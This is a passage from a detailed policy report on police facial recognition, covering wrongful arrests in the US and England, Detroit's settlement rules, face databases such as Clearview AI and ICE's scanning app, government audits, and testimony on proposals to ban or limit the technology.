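In September 2026 Lipps sued the City of Fargo and a police detective for false arrest (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She wants $10 million and a jury trial (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). Fargo police had acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026, but the city has asked the judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s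 $10 million suit*).

### Alvi Choudhury in England

British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a retrospective search matched him to security footage. Choudhury said he had never been to the city. Police held him for almost ten hours before releasing him.

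Choudhury's photograph was in the gallery because police had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021. He said that the man in the footage looked much younger and that the main resemblance was that both were brown men with curly hair. Thames Valley Police denied racial profiling and said officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest.

Bias plausibly contributed to Choudhury's arrest, given the National Physical Laboratory's results for Asian faces with the national database software. This case alone cannot confirm that, because the software also makes mistakes with white faces and the officers who checked the match agreed with it.

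### Where the checks failed

The table compares the five cases at each stage between the camera image and the arrest. "Alleged" marks a claim from a lawsuit that the police have not confirmed.

| Stage | Dillon | Williams | Woodruff | Lipps | Choudhury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe image | Phone pictures of a screen (alleged) | Dark still, face partly hidden by a hat | No clear fault known | No clear fault known | No clear fault known |
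| Gallery photo | Not known | Expired driving licence | Eight-year-old arrest photo | Probably an internet picture | Photo from an earlier wrongful arrest |
| Review | Sergeant reported a "93% match" | Examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates | Search result led to a lineup | Detective compared more photographs | Officers thought the faces matched |
| Lineup | Manager picked him after two months | Contractor who had seen only the video picked him | Victim picked her old photograph | None known | None known |
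| Alibi or other contrary evidence | Lived 300 miles away; no sighting of his vehicles | Police did not establish where he had been | Eight months pregnant | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | Said he had never been to the city |
| Warrant | Application left out evidence in his favour (alleged) | Relied on the search and lineup | Relied on the search and lineup | Relied on the search and photo comparison | Police arrested him without one |

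Better probe images would probably have helped Dillon and Williams, but there is no sign that they would have helped the other three. Banning lineups based on a face search would have removed an important piece of evidence against Dillon, Williams and Woodruff, but not against Lipps or Choudhury. In all five cases, police could have found a strong reason for doubt by asking where the suspect had been or, in Woodruff's case, by noticing that she was visibly pregnant.

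Most of the police agencies involved already had a rule that should have led them to inquire further. The Jacksonville Beach policy calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers to act on the department's "own identity determination", but does not explain what that determination requires. The ACLU complaint argues that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough, in which case the investigator would have followed the policy as he understood it.

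The search report in Williams's case carried a warning that the result was an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest. Detroit police adopted a similar rule in 2019, before they arrested Williams or Woodruff. Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had such a rule, according to a complaint described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), but a detective there allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio.

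A rule that a match is "only a lead" bars officers from arresting someone on the match alone, but they still have to decide how much more evidence they need. In these cases, the only other evidence was often a second opinion about the suspect's face. A more useful rule would specify which kinds of evidence count and require police to tell the judge about any evidence against the identification.

### Detroit's new rules

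In June 2024, Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to change how its police use facial recognition. They may no longer arrest someone based only on a search result or on a search result followed by a lineup. Before they put a person found by a face search into a lineup, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime.

The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. Police must review the cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

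The lineup rule would have applied to Williams, because only the search connected him to the theft. It would probably have protected Woodruff too, unless police had other evidence against her. Dillon's lineup would also have violated the rule if Jacksonville Beach had adopted it, because the investigator had no independent evidence when he requested the lineup.

Detroit police ran fewer facial recognition searches after the settlement. This reduces the chance of arresting a lookalike, but also of finding an offender. The drop could reflect either better judgement about when to search or reluctance to use the technology at all. To determine which, the city would need to publish how many searches before and after the settlement produced a lead that independent evidence later supported.

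The list of known wrongful arrests provides little evidence on whether the settlement reduced them. It includes three by Detroit police in the five years before the settlement, or 0.6 a year, and none in the two years after it. If nothing had improved, two years would produce 1.2 known cases on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 30%. Some cases also take years to become public.

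### How many wrongful arrests there are

In June 2026, the ACLU counted 15 known cases in the United States, involving police in ten states. Kentucky is not one of those states, so Osorio's arrest would bring the total to at least 16. Choudhury's arrest is not included because the count covers only the United States.

The amended complaint in Dillon's case names 14 of the people, and the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* adds Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno, Nevada. Sorted by year of arrest, the 15 cases are spread quite evenly:

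| Year of arrest | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The figures for recent years will probably rise as more cases become public, so they don't show that the problem has been stable. The complaint gives the month of arrest and the month of first publicity for 13 cases, and the median delay is eight months. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public almost five years later, in April 2026.

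People who are wrongly arrested also have reasons not to come forward. Someone released after a few hours may never learn that police used a face search, and may not want to publicise the accusation. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner would be especially hard to find, because the record would show only a conviction. In most known cases, the person had a strong alibi and a lawyer or reporter took an interest.

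In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether wrongful arrests involving facial recognition are becoming more common relative to police use of the technology. Their general method is to estimate harm and exposure to it in two periods, then compare how fast each has grown. They labelled the trend for facial recognition "unclassifiable" because they could not estimate the harm well enough to compare it with police use.

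The total number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because counts from news reports and lawsuits give only a minimum. Researchers found six matching entries in a database of AI incidents for each of two years, but estimated that the six from the later year, 2024, covered between 15 and 71 instances of harm. The ACLU documented only two arrests that year. One likely reason for the gap is that articles about the general problem retell older cases, which an automated count can mistake for new ones.

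Police use is no easier to measure. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of the searching, and nobody systematically counts theirs. As a substitute, the researchers used the share of cities whose police have the technology. The latest figure, from 2020, is 54 of 268 cities, or 20%. Extending the earlier trend gave estimates of 25% to 56% for 2025. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of exposure, because a city that runs ten searches a year would count as much as one that runs thousands.

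The study also has a dating error. Its stated comparison is between 2024 and 2025, but its counts of wrongful arrests are for 2022 and 2024. The error does not affect the conclusion, since better-matched years would still lack reliable totals.

A simple calculation shows how little the known cases reveal about the rate. Let *K* be the number of known wrongful arrests, *d* the share of all wrongful arrests that become known, *S* the number of searches and *a* the share of searches that lead to an arrest. The share of these arrests that are wrongful is then

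(*K* / *d*) / (*S* × *a*)

This illustration uses the 15 known cases and one million searches, roughly the number that Clearview AI had reported by March 2023. If every wrongful arrest becomes known and 10% of searches lead to an arrest, about one arrest in 6,700 is wrongful. If only a tenth of wrongful arrests become known and 1% of searches lead to an arrest, about one arrest in 67 is wrongful. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the true number of searches is probably much higher than a million, but nothing in the public record rules out either result.

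Police departments could narrow this range without waiting for a national system. A department knows which of its cases involved a face search, and it could check how many of the people it arrested in those cases were later cleared. Detroit's review of past warrants partly does this. Such a review would still miss innocent people who were convicted, but it would find those whose charges prosecutors quietly dropped.

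### Whether the investigation or the software is at fault

When the ACLU sued Detroit in 2021 over Williams's arrest, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake, according to the ACLU of Georgia. That defence is harder to maintain now that Detroit alone has three known cases. A better defence is that the software only suggested a name and that careless detectives were responsible for the arrests. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for bringing him a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

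Ordinary police work would have cleared Dillon or Lipps within days, and Biometric Update blames "lax police work" for what happened to Lipps. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) likewise faults police for treating candidate matches as probable cause. Detectives also arrest the wrong people after bad tips and mistaken eyewitness accounts, without any software.

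Without facial recognition, Dillon would almost certainly never have become a suspect. He lived 300 miles away and had no connection to the case, and his name had not come up in the investigator's search of local records. The facial recognition search also weakened the lineup as a safeguard by putting a lookalike in it. A mistaken tip from a neighbour would not normally do this, because the neighbour is not choosing the most similar face from millions of people.

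Careless investigation also occurs outside small departments that receive results from elsewhere. According to the ACLU complaint, Waters's own office arrested Jalil Richardson in March 2026 over a car theft in Jacksonville, although he had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. The search had returned him as an "85% match", and the only further step police took was a lineup. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, also found failures at nearly every step of a Jacksonville case, which suggests that the problem extends beyond one detective.

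The police reply is therefore a good argument for stricter rules on corroboration, but it does little to justify leaving the search process unchanged. The office that runs a search can refuse a bad probe image, report the whole candidate list and stop calling a similarity score a "match", even if the detective who receives the result is careless.

If poor investigation is the whole problem, a department that enforces strict corroboration should be able to search as often as before and make far fewer wrongful arrests. Detroit is the obvious place to test this, but its police both adopted stricter rules and ran fewer searches, so even if wrongful arrests there have become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

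## Audits and investigations of face databases

Police had Alvi Choudhury's photograph because they had wrongly arrested him once before. A more careful detective might have prevented his second arrest, but the photograph would still have been in the gallery for later searches.

A gallery can also harm people when the software matches faces correctly. Officers may stop someone over an offence that a court has already dealt with, because nobody updated the watchlist. An officer may use a police account to identify a stranger for private reasons. The risk depends on whose faces are in the gallery, how long they stay there and who can search them. These factors differ greatly between the four main kinds of gallery.

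| | Custody photos | Licence and passport photos | Clearview AI | Watchlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | People police have arrested, convicted or not | Most people who drive or travel abroad | Anyone whose face is on a public web page | People police want to arrest, check on or find |
| Legal basis | Police powers to photograph people they arrest | Licensing and passport law, plus agreements with police | The company denies that EU law applies; EU regulators found its gallery unlawful | Police powers and each force's policy |
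| Size | About 19 million images in the UK national database | Over 34 million in Pennsylvania alone (about 2019) | Over 60 billion images, by the company's count | About 18,000 entries in London, 8,000 in Western Australia |
| Checks and removal | On request in England and Wales; US police often keep them after an acquittal | New photo at renewal; no practical way to leave | No clear time limit, according to European regulators | British forces make a new list for each operation, then delete it |
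| Who can search | Police, often nationwide | The issuing agency, and police by agreement | Mainly police and government customers | Officers running the cameras |

### Custody photographs

Police photograph people when they arrest them, before any conviction. According to the National Academies, these photographs stay in the gallery in the United States even if prosecutors drop the case or a court acquits. If police make more arrests in one neighbourhood, the gallery keeps photographs of more of its residents, including those who did nothing wrong.

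In England and Wales, the High Court ruled against a similar practice in 2012. The Metropolitan Police had kept photographs of a woman arrested for assault and a 12-year-old boy arrested on suspicion of rape, although neither was charged. The judges held that the force's policy violated the right to private life and told the force to change it within months.

The Home Office finished its own review of custody images five years later. Since then, people without a conviction have been able to ask police to delete their photograph, and police should normally agree. But many people don't know they can ask, or that their photograph is in a national gallery. Police delete most unconvicted people's DNA profiles and fingerprints without a request, under a law that does not cover photographs.

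Ministers have explained that the custody-image systems have no automatic link to court results, so staff would have to check the records for millions of photographs by hand, which would be expensive. But the expense comes from how police built the systems, and people like Choudhury bear the consequences of leaving the photographs in place.

In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK for keeping a convicted drink-driver's photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile indefinitely, with no real possibility of review.

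Custody photographs also go out of date. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, warned in comments to the US Commission on Civil Rights that old or poor-quality gallery images make errors more likely (EPIC 2024). One example of an old image is Porcha Woodruff's booking photograph, which was eight years old.

A photograph filed under the wrong name could do more damage. If a man gives his brother's name when police arrest him, a later match to that photograph will lead them to the brother. Fingerprint checks should expose many such lies, but there seems to be no published audit of how many mislabelled photographs remain in police galleries.

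### Driving licences and passports

Licence and passport galleries include many people who have never had any contact with the police. Around 2019, *Facing the Future of Surveillance*, by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reported that about half of American adults were in a gallery that police could search. The FBI could search hundreds of millions of photographs, including licence photographs from states with more than 60 million drivers between them.

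People submit these photographs to get driving licences and passports, and police later gain access to them through agreements between agencies. EPIC objects that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reused passport photographs for face checks at the border, although many holders had applied before that programme existed. Anyone who wanted to keep their photograph out of such a database would have to give up the licence or passport.

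Police may search for some groups more than others even when the gallery includes nearly everyone. Detroit police can search booking, licence and state identity photographs that cover almost every Michigan resident. But EPIC points out that the city's Project Green Light cameras, at more than 700 locations, are concentrated in majority-black areas. Many of the probe images will therefore come from those areas.

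### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, whose software suggested Angela Lipps to police in North Dakota, collects its gallery from the internet. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* describes how automated programs visit social networks, news sites and public registers and copy every picture that contains a face. The company makes a template of each face and stores it with a link to the page where it appeared. An officer who uploads a probe image gets back similar faces and their links, which may lead to a name.

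Sixty billion images is more than seven for every person alive, so the gallery must contain many pictures of the same people, but the number of people in it is unknown. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026) that Clearview was testing a tool that can turn a match into a list of possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. If the match were wrong, detectives would receive a detailed file on an innocent person, and they might mistake the detail for corroboration.

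European regulators object to how Clearview builds its gallery, regardless of how accurate the system is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a face template that identifies someone as biometric data, unlike an ordinary photograph. A company can make such templates only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. The French regulator also said that people who post pictures online do not reasonably expect a company to use those pictures to build a search tool for police.

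Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it, because it has no place of business or customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). The regulators disagreed but have had little success enforcing their decisions.

| Country | Penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | Clearview did not challenge it |
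| Greece | €20 million, a deletion order and a ban | The regulator failed to deliver the decision to the company |
| France | €20 million | Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and the regulator added €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | Clearview filed no objection, which cost it the right to appeal |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million and a deletion order | Clearview was still fighting the case in October 2026 |

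The French figures come from IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, and the Dutch ones from Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties on*. The EU penalties total €95.7 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview ignores them and that European authorities have found no way to enforce them against an American company.

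In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria, where prosecutors can pursue managers personally. The managers could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). That threat may be more effective than another fine, at least for executives who want to travel to Europe.

The UK is the only one of these countries where Clearview appealed. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that a lower tribunal had found that UK data protection law did not cover the company's processing. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal mostly sided with the ICO. It held that the processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and so falls under UK law, even though Clearview's customers are foreign police and government agencies.

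The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine and the deletion order, but in December it let Clearview take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that, a year after the ruling, the company still denied that it monitors behaviour and argued that a deletion order could end its business. Deleting only UK residents' pictures could be difficult because web pictures are not labelled with the country where the person lives, but Clearview created that difficulty by collecting them without asking anyone.

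The European decisions may have deterred customers more than they changed Clearview's gallery. The Dutch regulator warned that organisations using Clearview in the Netherlands could expect heavy fines. But there is no sign that the company has deleted Europeans' photographs, so American police can probably still search them.

Illinois lets people sue companies directly over biometric data, and lawsuits there led to settlements with Clearview. One permanently barred the company from selling its database to most private businesses. Lawyers estimated that another, in 2024, could be worth over $50 million, although Clearview admitted no liability.

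### Watchlists

Police make watchlists by copying entries from other databases, along with any mistakes in them. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two academics who observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition, reported in 2019 that some entries were out of date. As a result, the cameras correctly matched people to the watchlist even though the courts had already dealt with their cases.

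The force could measure this problem by recording why officers take no action after an alert.

Forces also have wide discretion over whom to put on a watchlist. As POGO points out, a watchlist could be limited to highly dangerous people or include everyone ever arrested for a minor crime. Someone on the broader list could be stopped repeatedly even if every match were correct.

The best-documented case of a badly kept watchlist involves a retailer, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The National Academies report that Rite Aid used facial recognition in more than 60 stores and that staff asked people to leave because of false matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had put tens of thousands of people on its watchlist, many with poor pictures. A single entry caused more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores.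 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

A poor picture does more harm on a watchlist than in a custody gallery, because live facial recognition compares it with every passer-by. Police should check the quality of each watchlist picture before an operation and remove any entry that causes repeated false alerts.

### Untracked searches and untrained staff

For its report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems owned by states, companies or other outside organizations. Only one tracked which outside systems its employees used.

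The agency was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to FEDweek. Officials at another agency had to work from memory. A third agency first told the auditors that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches.

An agency that doesn't know about a search cannot check whether it was connected to a case. Six agencies told GAO that they had used facial recognition on images of the unrest and protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. They said they had searched only for people suspected of crimes, but outsiders cannot confirm this without complete records.

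Two years later, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reported that none of the seven agencies it examined had required training when they started using outside search services. Few of the FBI's users had completed any. FBI officials had told the bureau's ethics and privacy staff that training was mandatory for some users, but in practice the FBI only recommended it.

The audits led to changes. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and ICE's investigators now review every year who has access to Clearview. But in March 2026, almost five years after the first audit, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no full system for tracking searches and had not assessed the risks. Both had paused work on their own policies because the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold.

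CBP's field operations office let its two commercial facial recognition services lapse in 2023 and told staff to stop using them. But the agency has since arranged to buy 15 Clearview licences for intelligence staff, FedScoop reports.

Internal oversight has missed whole programmes as well as individual searches. EPIC obtained documents showing that the privacy office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not know that ICE, a DHS agency, was using Clearview. Inspectors later found that DHS had at first left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

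Even complete logs help only if someone reads them. In 2024 the police chief in Evansville, Indiana, reviewed his department's use of Clearview and noticed that one officer ran far more searches than his work could explain. The officer had used the software for personal purposes and entered real case numbers to hide it, so a rule requiring a case number would not have stopped him.

### Leaks and tampering

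An official investigation found that CBP failed to protect 184,000 images of travellers' faces before a data breach in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020). People cannot change their faces as easily as they can change a stolen password.

A 2026 audit found a similar weakness at the Transportation Security Administration, which screens US air passengers. A contractor could extract passport and licence images without the agency's knowledge, according to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026). This is not evidence that the contractor misused the images. Both cases involved travellers' pictures rather than a police gallery, but a police force that relies on contractors could have the same problem.

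The National Academies warn that central face databases could attract criminals and foreign governments. They also say face searches in public places could endanger undercover agents and protected witnesses. A stolen gallery with names attached would make such searches easier, though this risk remains hypothetical.

Tampering with a police gallery also appears hypothetical, as there is no well-known case of it. Someone able to edit the records could delete a friend's photograph or attach it to another person's name. Police would be unlikely to notice the deletion, because a search that fails to find someone looks the same whatever the reason. They could detect it by regularly comparing the gallery with a protected copy.

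### Immigration enforcement

Since 2025, ICE and CBP officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they meet in the street. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes how it works. The officer photographs the person, and the app searches CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search for them in the US government's largest biometric database. Officers had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026.

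The DHS face-scanning app draws on government databases that contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Officers have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that ICE also signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview in September 2025.

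People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app. DHS stores the photograph for 15 years, even if it shows a US citizen, according to an internal document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App, DHS*. The department also keeps photographs that match nobody. Police normally need grounds for an arrest before they can add someone to a custody gallery, but the government can keep these photographs after only a street encounter.

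During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, ICE's facial recognition app returned two different names for the same detained woman, and both were wrong, according to testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

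That position is hard to reconcile with the most recent known DHS policy, which bars facial recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement, as quoted in a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025). It is also wrong in principle, because even a correct match establishes only who someone is. The person's immigration status comes from the record attached to the photograph, and that record could be out of date if, for example, they have since become a citizen. A US birth certificate is direct evidence of citizenship, so it could correct an error in the record.

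DHS acknowledged in its privacy review that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* argues that this conflicts with the department's written policy, which requires notice. DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of Wired's reporting. The department's inspector general said in a February 2026 letter that an audit of its biometric data would address a number of the questions lawmakers had raised (Cuffari, 2026).

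ICE plans to give a similar app to local police who help enforce immigration law, potentially in more than 1,000 agencies, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* (Cox, 2026). Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that local officers would be making immigration decisions for which they have no training. It is also unclear how someone could challenge a wrong match.

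The app's effect on enforcement so far is hard to measure. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that it was integral to a federal operation in Minnesota in early 2026. They cite Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests, but that figure does not show how many began with a face scan.

British police have searched passport and immigration photographs for criminal investigations. Big Brother Watch and Privacy International published figures in August 2025 showing that searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. Searches of the passport database rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. These searches are a tiny share of all retrospective searches, but the two databases hold about 150 million photographs, mostly provided for travel or visas.

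### The case for larger galleries

Police who search only custody photographs will not find a murderer with no previous arrests. A database of driving licence photographs would probably include him, and it could also help police identify a dead or missing person with no criminal record.

A larger gallery could be fairer too. Suppose police have arrested 20% of one group and 5% of another, and each group has a million people. A custody gallery then contains 200,000 people from the first group and 50,000 from the second. If police run equal numbers of searches for each group, innocent people in the first group will be falsely matched about four times as often, even if the software treats every face alike. A licence gallery covering 90% of both groups would remove that gap.

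The licence gallery would contain 1.8 million people, compared with 250,000 in the custody gallery. At the same threshold, false matches would rise about sevenfold, because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. Correct matches would probably rise much less, since many offenders have been arrested before. If 60% of the people police search for are already in the custody gallery and 90% would be in the licence gallery, correct matches would rise by only 50%.

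More accurate software would weaken this objection, but the National Academies point out that some harms grow as facial recognition improves. If a gallery included everyone and the software never made a mistake, police could name every person in a photograph of a protest.

One compromise is to search custody photographs first and use licence photographs only for serious crimes, with a senior officer's approval. A police force could test what the second search adds by running the original probe images from solved cases against both galleries, using only cases in which independent evidence had established the offender's identity. It could then count how many more offenders and how many more innocent people the licence gallery returned.

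## Public testimony, consultations and opinion surveys

How many faces police should be able to search depends partly on what people will accept, and governments have asked witnesses, campaigners and the public about it. Their answers are good evidence of what officials have promised and what people want, but weaker evidence of how well the technology works, because most witnesses describe their own organisation's rules or argue for a policy. Readers can often check witnesses' factual claims against audits, police records and court papers.

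### Testimony in the United States

On 4 June 2019 the House Oversight Committee questioned federal agencies about facial recognition. *Watchdog says FBI has access to about 640M photographs* (2019) reports testimony from Kimberly Del Greco, a deputy assistant director of the FBI. She said the bureau searches faces only during an active investigation or an "assessment", which can come before a formal investigation. To search a state's photographs, the FBI sends the state a probe image, and trained federal agents review the candidates.

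Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told the same hearing that the FBI's own mugshot database held about 36 million photographs. Access to licence photographs in 21 states and to other collections raised the total to about 640 million. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that she also said the FBI had not adequately responded to five GAO recommendations. FCW's *Are federal facial recognition programs supported by existing law?* (2019) reports that the committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, said systems "not ready for prime time" were putting Americans in jeopardy.

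Del Greco's description of trained reviewers does not apply to every later FBI search. In 2023, GAO found that FBI staff had also used outside search services and that few of the staff who used them had completed any training.

In April 2020 a presidential commission on law enforcement took evidence on police technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reduction of Crime Hearing* (2020) lists a police chief, a prosecutor, an FBI scientist and a Justice Department lawyer on its technology panel. The commission's technology working group also heard from a critic, Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). He rejected the comparison of facial recognition to an officer with a photographic memory. Texas police could search 48 million photographs, and an officer looking at one per second would need more than 555 days to view them all.

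In 2024 the US Commission on Civil Rights asked for comments on federal use of facial recognition. EPIC called for a ban but overstated some of its evidence, saying that NIST's 2019 study had found black people "typically 100x more likely to be misidentified" than white people. NIST's results vary far too much between products for any single figure to be typical.

EPIC also said that everyone wrongfully arrested in the publicly reported cases was black. That is no longer true if British cases are included, since POST describes the man arrested in January 2026 as Asian. Even when nearly all the known victims are black, the reported cases cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the software and how much from whom police choose to search for.

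Some of the people wrongly arrested have given their own accounts in lawsuits. In his complaint, Robert Dillon says he came to avoid talking to children in public, a harm that error rates do not measure.

### Evidence to British MPs

In May 2023 a House of Commons committee heard from Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had just tested the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* gives the results. At thresholds of 0.64 or higher, the software returned no false positives from a watchlist of 178,000. Between 0.60 and 0.62 it returned eight, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 it falsely identified significantly more black people than white or Asian people. Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute told MPs that 22 of the 33 people falsely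 identified at 0.56 were black.

Mansfield said he believed police did not use the lower settings. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police used 0.6 in 2024–25, which narrowly supports him. Eight errors are too few to show that the imbalance had gone. Even if five of the eight had involved black people, roughly the same proportion as at 0.56, chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven about one time in 11, assuming a third of the people in the test were black.

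POST's briefing summarises the 2023 analysis as finding "no difference in performance between different population groups". Without the threshold, that summary is misleading.

Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police told the committee that the force had used the system three times since the results came out, with no false positives. Three deployments are weak evidence, and the force's later records are much more useful. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, warned that the laboratory had tested "a single version of a single system". He was right to be cautious. The same laboratory later found that results from the Cognitec software, which forces use for retrospective searches, differed greatly between ethnic groups.

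### Three claims checked against the record

Police and officials often say that a match is only a lead and never the sole basis for an arrest. In each of the five wrongful arrests compared earlier, the evidence police had besides the search result was another judgement about the suspect's face, made by a witness, a detective or the arresting officers. Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit alleges that a Kentucky detective relied on the match alone, which, if true, would contradict the claim that this never happens.

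POGO told the presidential commission that using a bad match as a lead is dangerous even if the match never reaches court, and compared it to basing an investigation on contaminated DNA. It also cited a New York case in which officers texted a witness a single photograph from a face search and asked, "Is this the guy…?" The officers could truthfully have said they had both a match and a witness, but the witness's answer would have been very weak evidence.

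POGO's claim that live facial recognition is far more likely to produce misidentifications than genuine matches is out of date. It cited error rates of 91% in South Wales and 98% in London. The South Wales figure matches the force's early records. But in London in 2026, at most 2.3% of alerts were false, counting every unconfirmed alert as a mistake. POGO can still object to live facial recognition on privacy grounds.

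The Home Office announced in November 2026 that its new software for retrospective searches was "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". It expects forces to be able to adopt the software from 2027. The National Physical Laboratory found no errors over a wide range of thresholds, but differences between groups reappeared outside that range. The test therefore supports only the weaker claim that no bias was detected at suitable thresholds.

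### Prohibit, limit or expand

EPIC wants federal law enforcement to stop using facial recognition altogether. Its main argument is that people who fear being identified may stay away from protests. Like the National Academies, it thinks this danger could grow as accuracy improves. A coalition letter in the record of the 2019 House hearing asked for a federal moratorium, which would suspend use but not necessarily end it permanently.

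EPIC also doubts that agencies would obey strict rules, because several have failed to carry out privacy assessments that the law already required. GAO's audits give EPIC good reason for this doubt. But a ban might also be broken unnoticed, since an agency that did not know its staff had run more than 1,000 searches might not notice them running banned ones.

On effectiveness, EPIC cites New Orleans, where the council lifted a ban on facial recognition after violent crime rose. According to reporting that EPIC quotes, about a year later the searches had rarely been associated with arrests, and police had used them disproportionately on black people. This is a reason to doubt the technology's value in New Orleans, but elsewhere it has helped police find missing people and dangerous offenders, and a complete ban would give up those benefits.

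POGO would allow police to use facial recognition under strict limits. Police would need a warrant based on probable cause, could search only in serious cases, and would have to tell defendants about the search. POGO would make exceptions for emergencies and for identifying victims and missing people. It says a warrant would rarely obstruct a legitimate search, since police usually have a picture of someone committing a crime. Limiting searches to serious offences is meant to prevent selective enforcement, as when Baltimore police used face searches during protests to find and arrest people with outstanding warrants.

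A warrant requirement would help prevent police from monitoring protesters, but it would do little for someone who is misidentified, like Robert Williams. A judge could approve a search because the probe image clearly shows a theft, and the software could still return the wrong person. Telling defendants that police used facial recognition is more useful against misidentification, because a defence lawyer could then ask for the original image and the other candidates the software returned. POGO says that defendants are almost never told.

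British supporters of strict limits disagree about how deployments should be approved. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, wants prior authorisation. In an emergency, police could start without it but would have to request it within 24 hours, as under the EU's AI Act. Gikay (2026), a legal academic, would keep internal police approval for most deployments and require independent approval for those that need closer scrutiny. He would also set stricter rules for searches of databases that were not created for policing. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the rules to cover other public bodies that enforce the law, including the tax and benefits authorities.

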